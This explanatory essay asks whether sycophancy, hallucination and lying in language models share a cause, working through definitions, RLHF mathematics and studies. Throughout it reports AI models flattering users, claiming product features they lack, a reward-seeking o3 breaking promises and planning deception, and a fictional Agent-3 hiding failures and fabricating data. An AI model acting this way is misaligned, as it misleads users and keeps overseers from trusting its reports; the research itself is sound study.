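# Whether sycophancy, hallucination and lying in language models share one cause

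## What the three behaviours are, and what sharing a cause would mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting text, and some of what they write is false. Researchers have given most attention to three failures: inventing facts (hallucination), agreeing with or flattering users (sycophancy), and asserting something false despite having enough information to identify it as false (lying). Public discussion often treats all three as a single trend towards dishonesty. If they share one cause, a single fix might eliminate them all. Otherwise, reducing sycophancy may do nothing to reduce hallucination.

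Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and it answers "Sydney". The model may never have learned the capital and may have named Sydney because it has read more about Sydney than any other Australian city. Or it may know the capital and answer correctly at first, then switch when the user insists on Sydney. Or it may know the capital but say Sydney to win a point in a quiz against the user. The answer is the same in all three cases. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation about a false claim that a supplement treats anxiety, which could come from missing information, agreement with the user or an objective such as keeping the user engaged.

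Real transcripts are messier. In one from *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a small model trying to locate the Sydney Opera House writes that Sydney "is the capital", then decides that the building is in Petersham. In another, from *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), a user claims that Erdenet is the capital of Mongolia. The model reasons that the capital is definitely Ulaanbaatar and that the user is wrong, but when asked whether Ulaanbaatar is the capital, it answers "false". That answer sides with the user, but it could equally be a mix-up over which statement to judge. In the same passage, the model also places Erdenet, a copper town in the north, in the south and says it has gold.

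### Truth, belief and statement

Three quantities help to sort such cases: what is true, what the model believes, and what it states.

| Why the model answers "Sydney" | Truth | Belief | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not know | Canberra | none, or a wrong one | Sydney |
| It yields to an insistent user | Canberra | Canberra | Sydney |
| It has a reason to mislead | Canberra | Canberra | Sydney |

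Hallucination, which some researchers call confabulation, is stating something false as fact without the knowledge to support it. Sycophancy is agreeing with, yielding to or praising the user because of who is asking or what they want, without evidence to justify it. Lying is stating something that contradicts the model's belief, in a setting where the receiver is supposed to accept it. The bottom two rows of the table are identical, so the quantities in it can't be used to distinguish sycophancy from lying. That requires knowing why the statement differs from the model's belief.

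A model's belief, as the term is used here, is the answer it gives consistently when someone asks neutrally and without pressure. The term implies nothing about consciousness. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which measures lying by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, asks about a fact three times in neutral wording. It adds two indirect questions when the answer is a yes or a no, and records "no belief" if the replies conflict. If the direct question is whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, an indirect one might ask where a tourist should go to see the national parliament. A model that names three different cities when asked for the capital three times has no belief about it, so none of those answers can count as a lie.

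Whether one belief really stands behind a model's many answers is something researchers can test. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, took 500 cases in each of three settings (screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments) and put 16 differently framed questions about each case to a range of models. They then assumed that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, drives all 16 replies. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, the assumption is

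log-odds of "yes" = α<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> · log-odds(*z*), with β<sub>j</sub> above zero,

so that a stronger belief can only make "yes" likelier. They estimated *z* from some replies and predicted the others. For highly capable models the predictions ranked the unseen replies with a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Weak models did much worse. In the best models, one plain request for a probability carried over 90% of the predictive power of all the other replies together. Neutral questioning is therefore a decent instrument for strong models, at least on judgments like these, and a shakier one for the small or old models on which part of the literature rests.

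A model's beliefs can also change during a conversation. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the probabilities the models then reported depended on which line of reasoning they had happened to write. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give a clearer example in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. Gemini's claim to be Qwen contradicts what it says elsewhere, but Smith and colleagues think it is better to treat the claim as sincere.

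### What intent adds

Philosophers usually require more of a lie than a mismatch between belief and statement. On the traditional account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement, believes it false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by making up a location for his comrade, and the prisoner has lied on this account even though the comrade turns out to be there. White lies also count as lies, but a misleading statement that the speaker believes true does not. According to *Lying and Deception*, several philosophers dispute the requirement of intent.

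Nobody can observe a model's intent directly, so the working definition of lying relies on the setting instead. Ren and colleagues build the intent into their scenarios, such as press statements that an audience would plausibly rely on, and do not check for it separately. Smith and colleagues doubt that this is enough. In one of those scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent who guards a secure facility and must answer the President's questions. It included stage directions about its own posture in its response, which makes the response look like fiction, and writing fiction is not lying. Smith and colleagues also compare the model to a dog that whines at the door and, once outside, plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to influence what its owner believes, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. One clue is whether it keeps whining when its owner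 is plainly sceptical. Researchers can run a similar test on a model by varying its prompt.

The belief half of the definition is also hard to verify. To test lie detectors, researchers train models to say false things. Cooney and Africa (2026), in *Did you lie?*, report that such models often cannot be shown to believe the opposite of what they say, so earlier results, good and bad, are hard to interpret. They built 13 replacement models whose hidden beliefs they could confirm in the models' written reasoning.

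### Where the categories overlap and where they leave gaps

A sycophantic answer can also be a lie. If a model still believes that Australia's capital is Canberra but says Sydney to please a user who will rely on the answer, its reply meets both definitions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) constructs its test cases this way. It finds the model's own answer to a multiple-choice question, has the user favour a different option, and counts agreement with the user as sycophantic.

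But a changed answer may also be sincere. Users are sometimes right, and an objection can prompt a model to find a real mistake. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, point out that the usual score, the share of answers that flip after pushback, doesn't distinguish correcting a mistake from giving in. They replayed about 760,000 conversations with eleven frontier models, comparing each with the same conversation without the user's objection. On moral questions, the ranking of models by how far they moved when a user asserted the opposite view was almost uncorrelated with the ranking by how far they moved when a user merely challenged the answer (an average correlation of −0.01 across ten models). GPT-5-mini shifted by 38.1 percentage points under a fairly confident opinion and by 4.7 under a hedged challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figures were 13.1 and 21.7. It therefore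 helps to distinguish deference (moving towards an answer that someone in the prompt has stated) from capitulation (abandoning an answer already given when the user objects).

Some sycophancy also involves no factual claim that could be checked, as when a model calls a dull poem brilliant.

Other errors fit none of the three names. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) took questions that models had answered wrongly and asked them again with paraphrases, changed instructions and different sampling settings, none of which supplied a hint. Some errors survived every rewording, but in other cases the model gave the right answer. Kim and colleagues call the second kind "semantic illusions", like the mistake people make when they say that Moses took two of each animal onto the ark, even though they know it was Noah. In these cases the model has the fact, no user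 is pressing for the wrong answer, and the error serves no goal. The division between the two kinds stabilised after about ten paraphrases, but the count of errors caused by missing knowledge is still an upper bound, because another wording might have produced the right answer.

The choice of definitions can settle whether the three behaviours share a cause before any evidence is considered. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) counts any visible claim that is false against a chosen reference as hallucination, whatever the model knows, so all three Sydneys are hallucinations. Shi and colleagues define deception as output that systematically produces false beliefs in its readers, which would include all three behaviours. Either definition may suit its purpose, but neither can show whether the behaviours arise in the same way, because both set aside the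 differences in question.

Sycophancy is the most loosely defined of the three terms. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and classifies sycophancy by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through framing, tone and omission. Most of the papers, 44, cover open agreement with a user's checkable error, and only one covers tacit deference to a user's competence or status.

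Ye and colleagues then surveyed 106 experts, 47 of whom had written papers in the review. Almost all the experts (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they agreed much less on what it is. They rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), and individual experts' ratings matched poorly, with a reliability of 0.184 where 1 would be perfect. The group's average ratings were very reliable (0.960). Abandoning a correct answer after pushback had the highest average, while unwarranted praise scored 1.74 and deferential language only 0.21.

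These differences also affect measurement. Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, but as the least on ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and framing in personal advice. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) also gives evidence that sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions are separate inside models. Of the experts, 88.7% agreed that training on human preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy, but this is informed opinion and doesn't cover hallucination or lying.

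### Speech indifferent to truth

The three behaviours might still be grouped under an older idea, "bullshit", which is the name the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave in 1986 to speech that is indifferent to truth. A liar, Frankfurt wrote in *On Bullshit*, has to think he knows the truth, because he needs his statements to be false. The bullshitter "does not care whether the things he says describe reality correctly" and picks whatever suits his purpose.

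Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, apply this to language models and treat hallucination and sycophancy as two forms of it. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation, over many statements, between the probability the model assigns to a statement being true and whether it claims that the statement is true. When claims follow belief, *r* is near 1 and the index near 0. A model that systematically asserted the opposite of its beliefs would have *r* near −1 and again an index near 0, which fits Frankfurt's point that the liar keeps an eye on the facts. Claims unrelated to belief push the index towards 1. A model that says Sydney to users who favour Sydney, and Canberra to users who favour Canberra, would score high.

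The index also splits hallucination in two. A model scores low if it faithfully reports a mistaken belief and high if it ignores its beliefs. Indifference to the truth can also occur alongside lying, as Frankfurt later accepted, because advertisers who do not care what is true may still know that a claim is false. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, suggest testing whether the speaker would have said the same thing, for the same reason, whether or not they believed it. Someone who says that it always rains in Chicago, purely to sell an umbrella, would have. Researchers can try something similar on a model by changing the facts it has and watching whether its claim changes. Still, "bullshit" is a description, and behaviours that fit the same description can have different causes, just as smoke and a virus can both cause coughs.

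### How a model is made

Much of the dispute over causes is about when a behaviour enters a model. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict each next word from the words before it. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge of the world but has not yet been trained to be an assistant. If its training text links Australia with Sydney far more often than with Canberra, it may predict "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is", even though the capital is Canberra.

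Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in several steps. Developers first fine-tune the model to imitate example answers. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that traditional versions of this step force the model to complete every answer and give it no way to express uncertainty. The next step is preference optimization, in which people compare answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, the reward model, learns to predict people's choices, and the assistant learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on the comparisons themselves, without a reward model. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests.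 The grader is the person, reward model or automatic check that scores the answers.

No grader measures truth perfectly, so a plausible answer can score well without being right. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) observes that reward models are imperfect proxies for truth. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students taking a hard exam, who have reason to guess when a blank answer earns nothing. They argue that false statements first arise from the statistics of pretraining and persist because most tests give no credit for answering "I don't know".

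### Three meanings of "one cause"

"One cause" can mean that some feature of the training data or the reward reinforces all three behaviours. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) makes this kind of argument about two of them, treating hallucination as formally the same problem as sycophancy. In both, the learner fails to distinguish the real goal from an easier substitute, which is fluency for hallucination and the user's agreement for sycophancy. "One cause" can also mean that the same components inside the trained model produce all three behaviours, so switching them off would stop all three. Or it can mean that whatever makes models more capable also makes all three behaviours more common, or all three less common.

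Any of these can hold without the others. For example, a shop assistant might flatter customers, guess at specifications and conceal faults in a shop that pays a bonus for high customer ratings. If all three habits help earn the bonus, they share a pressure. But the flattery may be a reflex, the guessing may come from poor memory and the concealment may be deliberate. A year's experience may also end the guessing while making the concealment more skilful.

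If the shop assistant had no bonus but couldn't bear awkward pauses, and said whatever would end them, one mechanism would produce all three habits. The assistant may still have learned to fill pauses with guesses from school exams, and with compliments from a touchy parent. Experience would still reduce only the guessing, because someone who knows the stock has fewer pauses to fill when customers ask about it.

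Finally, suppose the three habits have separate rewards and separate workings, but the assistant gets better at the job and so serves twice as many customers. All three habits would then occur more often. The same could plausibly happen with models, because a more capable model that writes longer answers has more places to invent, flatter or mislead.

Each meaning of "shared cause" needs different evidence. To test for a shared pressure, researchers can change the reward and see which behaviours change. To test for a shared mechanism, they can intervene on the model's internal activity while it runs. To test for shared growth, they can compare weaker and stronger models, though three behaviours with separate causes could still follow the same trend.

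## The view that training for approval produces all three

The simplest candidate for a shared cause is training for approval. On this view, flattery, invention and lying can all earn high scores from whoever grades a model's answers, so training teaches all three. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) credits the idea to the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who suggested in 2021 that training on human judgments could lead models to exploit weaknesses in those judgments and give answers that appeal to evaluators but are wrong.

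The argument begins with the fact that graders can't always tell whether an answer is true and useful. A rater who spends a few minutes on a comparison can't check every date in a biography, and a user who asks about a rash usually can't tell a good diagnosis from a bad one. Both have to judge partly by how the answer looks, so a false answer that looks better than the true one will score higher.

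Training on people's ratings can reward sycophancy, hallucination and lying for the same reason: raters often don't notice what is wrong with a reply. If a user shares a business plan with a fatal flaw, sycophantic praise will probably get a higher rating than pointing out the flaw, and that rating will be in the training data before the business fails. If someone asks who founded a small museum and the model can't answer reliably, a hallucinated name and date look better than "I don't know", and few raters will look them up. If a programmer asks for a bug fix and the model only makes the error message disappear, lying that the bug is fixed will score better than admitting failure, unless the programmer looks closely.

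The model doesn't need to want approval, or even to represent its grader, for this to happen, because training makes habits that score well more common either way. In a stronger version of the view, a capable model will also work out what its grader rewards and aim for that directly.

### One trend in a scenario

In *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast written as a story, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains a series of models that become "increasingly good at deceiving humans to get rewards". One of them, Agent-3, tells "white lies to flatter its users" and "covers up evidence of failure". It uses statistical tricks to make dull experimental results look exciting, and before its honesty training it sometimes fabricates data. These incidents become rarer as training continues, which could mean that Agent-3 "has learned to be more honest" or that it has "gotten better at lying".

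That ambiguity follows from the approval argument. If training penalises only the lies that graders catch, a model can improve its score by lying less or by lying better, and the graders' records will look the same either way. In the story, Agent-3 passes honesty tests on well-defined machine learning tasks, where researchers can tell honest answers from dishonest ones. On philosophical questions it still says what users want to hear, and on politics it agrees with any user whose opinions it knows.

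Ordinary hallucination doesn't follow the trend, though. By August 2027 in the story, OpenBrain assures the President that the hallucinations of earlier models "have been hammered out". Agent-3's fabricated data is closer to lying, since a model that makes up experimental results has the information that it never obtained them. So although the scenario groups flattery, cover-ups and fabrication together, hallucination disappears in it while sycophancy and lying become more skilful.

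### When optimization raises agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, turn the sycophancy part of the argument into mathematics. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and divide the possible replies into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let π<sub>0</sub>(*y*) be the probability that the model gives reply *y* before RLHF, and *r*(*y*) the reward for that reply. In an idealised form of RLHF, which seeks reward while staying close to the starting model, the trained model gives reply *y* with probability

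π<sub>β</sub>(*y*) = π<sub>0</sub>(*y*) · e<sup>β*r*(*y*)</sup> / *Z*,

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a share *p* of the starting model's replies agree with the user, training changes that share by

*p*(1 − *p*) · (*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>) / *Z*,

where *m*<sub>1</sub> is the average of e<sup>β*r*</sup> over the agreeing replies and *m*<sub>0</sub> is the same average over the correcting ones. Agreement rises exactly when *m*<sub>1</sub> is larger than *m*<sub>0</sub>. When training pushes only gently, this comes down to whether agreeing replies have the higher average reward.

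Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and every reply that corrects the user gets a reward of 0.5. The table shows the share of replies that agree with the user in three made-up cases.

| Starting share and reward for agreeing | Before training | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% agree; each scores 1 | 20% | 20.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% |
| 1% agree; each scores 1 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
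| 20% agree; one in ten scores 3, the rest 0 | 20% | 19.8% | 30.6% | 79.1% |

In the top row, a half-point advantage doubles the rate of agreement when β reaches 2. In the middle row the advantage is the same, but the model rarely agreed to begin with, so there is little to amplify. In the bottom row, agreeing replies have the lower average reward (0.3 against 0.5), and gentle training reduces agreement slightly. Under harder training, the few agreeing replies that score 3, perhaps because they are unusually charming, come to dominate.

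The rewards come from people's choices. Under Bradley–Terry, the standard model of pairwise comparisons, a reward model learns to score the agreeing reply half a point higher than the correcting one if raters choose it 62% of the time. But a majority for agreement doesn't always make the reward favour agreement, because the relevant average is over log-odds, which give a lopsided vote extra weight. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeing reply in nine pairs out of ten, and 99% reject it in the tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.09, and the learned reward slightly favours correction.

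Shapira and colleagues then tested real, publicly available reward models. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they instructed a model to write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on 30–40% of prompts. Next they took several replies from a model for each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had the higher average reward and fell on the others. So the same training pressure can make a model more sycophantic on one question and less so on another, and on most of these prompts it pushed towards correcting the user.

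Their main theorem holds for any behaviour that one can detect in a reply. The equation that predicts when training will make agreeing with the user more common also applies to inventing a fact or hiding a failure. This is the most exact version of the approval view, with one rule covering all three behaviours. But the rule has to be applied to each behaviour separately. Raters might reward flattery while punishing invention, for example because they can look up facts but not whether a poem is good. Whether all three rise together therefore depends on what raters reward.

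### What people reward

The early evidence concerns replies that agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive. They used those features to predict which reply the human rater had preferred. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time on unseen pairs, about as often as those of a large preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies. When Sharma and colleagues optimized replies against the preference model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

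Agreeing with a user is often correct, so a preference for agreeable replies is not necessarily a preference for sycophancy. To check this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues labelled whether each user's claim was valid in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). In the Anthropic data, annotators preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' replies, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Much of the preference appeared where the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters in Chatbot Arena still favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, but annotators in Community Alignment favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points.

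This weakens the simple explanation that people like flattery and models learn it from them. Whether people reward agreement with false claims depends on who they are and how they are asked. A model might also learn to agree in general from sound data, if most users in the dataset are right and raters correctly reward agreement with them. Even a weak average preference can matter, because hard optimization can turn a slight advantage into a large change in behaviour, as in the table above.

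Automatic graders can have the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that would lead an automatic judge to favour sycophantic replies. They then trained a small Llama model with judges that either emphasised or suppressed those values. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasising judges agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the result shows that a badly written marking scheme can teach sycophancy, but not how often this happens.

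The best evidence that people can't easily give sycophantic replies lower ratings comes from three experiments with 2,405 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict they had had with a chatbot over eight rounds. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the two experiments that compared AI replies only, they also trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

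The sycophantic replies, which participants preferred, also made them more convinced that they were in the right (by 25–62%, depending on the experiment) and less willing to apologise or make amends (by 10–28%). Many called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". This matches the approval argument, in which the grader mistakes flattery for quality and scores it accordingly. However, Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on these ratings. They also compared approving replies only with disapproving ones, so a tactful reply in between might have scored well too.

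### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI accidentally ran something close to the missing experiment. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement, said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

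OpenAI's checks before release failed to catch the sycophancy. Its standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and trusted the favourable results. Users' approval was therefore both a reward in training and a reason to release the model.

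The ratings also came from the people who had written the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces the most sycophantic rewards, because a user with a mistaken belief will tend to favour the reply that shares it. The GPT-4o case fits their conjecture but can't confirm it, since OpenAI changed several things at once, including the model's use of memory. The episode is strong evidence that training for approval can produce sycophancy in a widely used product. It doesn't show whether such training also produces hallucination or lying, because OpenAI didn't report whether the updated model did more of either. It does show that a reward can restrain sycophancy, since another reward had apparently been doing so.

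### From agreement to invention and concealment

Training for approval can explain all three behaviours only if graders also reward invention and concealment. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), now a historical result, tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. It used two tasks whose answers a computer could check: questions about a text, and programming problems. Skilled people judged the model's answers from before and after RLHF without seeing the correct ones. If RLHF taught the model to persuade, rather than only to do the tasks better, approval should rise more than correctness, and judges should accept more of the wrong answers. The study reports that RLHF did teach the model to mislead on both tasks, although nobody had asked for this. However, a persuasive wrong answer could be either a hallucination or a lie, and counting approvals doesn't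 distinguish between them.

Liang and colleagues came closer to separating the two. In their simulated shop, an assistant helps a customer who wants a product with a particular feature, such as 5G. The assistant's private information shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or leaves the feature out. The researchers compared the assistant's claims before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

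| What the assistant's information says | Claims the feature is there, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

An unsupported positive claim matches the definition of hallucination, and a positive claim about a feature that the product lacks looks like a lie. In both cases the assistant tells the customer what they hope to hear. This is the nearest thing to a direct demonstration of the approval view, because one change in reward raised the rates of both unsupported claims and claims that contradicted the assistant's information. Liang and colleagues measured the model's beliefs separately with multiple-choice questions and concluded that it had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it.

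Still, a single habit of telling customers that the product has what they want would produce the whole pattern, without the model learning to invent in one case and deceive in another. After training, the assistant said yes more often in every row, including the one where yes was true. It still made some use of its information, since it reported a missing feature as missing in 25.8% of cases. But the experiment used small Llama models and a reward aimed directly at satisfaction, while commercial developers combine many rewards, some of which favour accuracy.

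More recent evidence comes from models trained mainly on tasks that programs can score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* whether a model has habits that happen to score well or adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The two kinds of model are hard to tell apart because they behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends.

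They solved this by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos, articles and transcripts. In one set, an automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while company leaders insisted on honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on any of this, so imitation couldn't explain a difference between the copies. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the work only by breaking the promise.

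Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%. On a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report to regulators, the gap also widened during training. A broken promise is a lie only if the model never meant to keep it, but in one transcript the model plans to make the promise and break it, and calls this "explicit deception".

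A similar pattern appeared in harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Over the training run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and company leaders, while its preferences between users and leaders changed comparatively little. These results support the stronger version of the approval view, in which a model learns to seek the grader's approval, but they come from a single run.

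Training for approval doesn't always make a model sycophantic toward its user. In one transcript, a user asks for an odd number, but the model sees a note indicating that the grader rewards even ones and ignores the user's request. Seeking approval means pleasing the user when the user is the grader, but it can mean disregarding the user when the grader is a program. So the approval view doesn't predict that sycophancy and lying will always increase together. A developer that replaced users' ratings with automatic tests might see less flattery and more concealed failure, both caused by the same pressure for approval.

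### Errors that come before approval

Even if approval rewards all three behaviours, it may work through different parts of the model. Højmark and colleagues allow for this, suggesting that a model might rely on rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary conversation but reason explicitly about graders when a task resembles its training exercises. The rules of thumb could produce flattery without any representation of a grader, while the explicit reasoning would need one. Removing what produces the concealment might then leave the flattery unchanged.

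Another difficulty is that training for approval can't have caused behavior that was there before it. A base model already gives false answers before anyone has approved or disapproved of anything, and some measurements find sycophancy at that stage too. In the equation of Shapira and colleagues, optimization only reweights replies that the starting model could already give, so if the model never agrees with false claims, no amount of reward will change that. They say that optimization amplifies biases without creating them, and their definition of sycophancy leaves out mistakes that a model would make with no user's opinion in the prompt.

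Defenders of the view can answer that tests and benchmarks are graders too, along with people and reward models. Højmark and colleagues define the term broadly enough to include the scoring of a finished model. Developers compare versions by their test scores and keep the best. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues prove that this rewards guessing. On this account, pretraining produces the false statements, and approval explains why later training doesn't get rid of them.

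This is a good explanation of why hallucination persists, but it changes what approval means. The original argument was about graders who can't check an answer and so reward whatever looks good. A benchmark with an answer key marks "Sydney" wrong however confidently the model says it. Guessing improves the score on such a test only because a wrong answer is penalized no more than a blank one. Counting next-word prediction as winning approval too would solve the timing problem, but then every behaviour a model learns would be a product of approval, and the view would no longer explain anything particular about these three.

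The two kinds of grading also call for different remedies. Graders with more time, more knowledge or better tools would catch more flattery and more hidden failures, so training would reward both less. But a perfectly informed grader that gave no credit for "I don't know" would still reward a model for guessing the capital of Australia. To change that, developers would have to penalise wrong answers or give some credit for admitting ignorance, and neither step would help users recognise flattery.

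## The view that each behaviour has its own cause

The alternative view is that sycophancy, hallucination and lying look alike but have different causes. On this view, models hallucinate because they lack knowledge, flatter because they give too much weight to what the user says or wants, and lie because a falsehood serves some goal or instruction.

Suppose again that a model says Australia's capital is Sydney. If it never learned the capital, putting an encyclopedia entry in the prompt should correct it. If it is giving in to an insistent user, the entry adds nothing new, but deleting the user's claim should bring back "Canberra". If it is lying to win a quiz, neither change will help, but removing the prize might. If a different change corrects each error, that suggests the errors have different causes.

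### Missing knowledge and hallucination

The best support for this view is a mathematical result about hallucination. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Kalai and Vempala proved that a base model that imitates its training text well will state falsehoods at a predictable rate, even if every sentence in that text is true. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

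The proof shows that a model will make errors if it produces each kind of statement about as often as the training text does, which is what pretraining rewards. A model can avoid errors by always answering "I don't know" or by only reciting documents from error-free training text, but it would then not match the training text in this way.

It works by comparing writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of statements in which half come from the training text, and so are true, and half are random picks from all the plausible falsehoods. Any language model can sort this pile, because it gives every statement a probability. Kalai and colleagues treat the model as accepting a statement if its probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and as rejecting it otherwise. A model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

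err ≥ 2 · err<sub>sort</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err<sub>sort</sub> is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly, and |*V*| is the number of true statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

The model can sort wrongly by accepting a falsehood or by rejecting a truth. Any falsehood it accepts has a probability above 1/|*E*| but makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the pile, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears in the pile. This is where the 2 in the formula comes from. Suppose the truths it rejects make up 30% of the training text. If the model is calibrated, 30% of its own output also lies below the threshold. Nearly all of that 30% must be false, because there are only |*V*| true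 statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|.

When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Leaving aside leap years and "I don't know" answers, there is one true statement about a person's birthday and there are 364 false ones. If the birthday never appears in the training text, a model with no other information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true statement, which fills half the pile, so err<sub>sort</sub> is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's real error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%. Einstein's birthday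 appears in many documents, so a good model puts nearly all its probability on the right date and sorts the pile correctly, and the formula sets no minimum error rate.

### Why facts seen once set a floor

A model's overall error rate depends on how often it has to state a fact that was missing from its training text. Nobody can count missing facts directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the number of facts that appear exactly once in the text to estimate how often this happens.

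Suppose the training text contains ten mentions of birthdays: four of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each for three private people. If you remove one mention at random, there is a 30% chance that it belongs to one of the private people and so appears nowhere in the other nine. About 30% of any further mentions should therefore concern people whose birthdays aren't in the text. A calibrated model states such birthdays about as often as the world's text does, and almost all its guesses are wrong. The model may have memorised the three birthdays that appear once, but they still indicate how many others are missing from the text.

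Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound. If a share *s* of *N* training examples are facts that appear only once, then with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. For birthdays with *s* = 20% and a billion examples, a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18.9% of the time. With a million examples the guarantee drops to 7.7%, because chance could then account for more of the pattern. They also describe a calibrated model that, in the billion-example case, would be wrong at most about 20% of the time, so the floor can't be much higher than they say.

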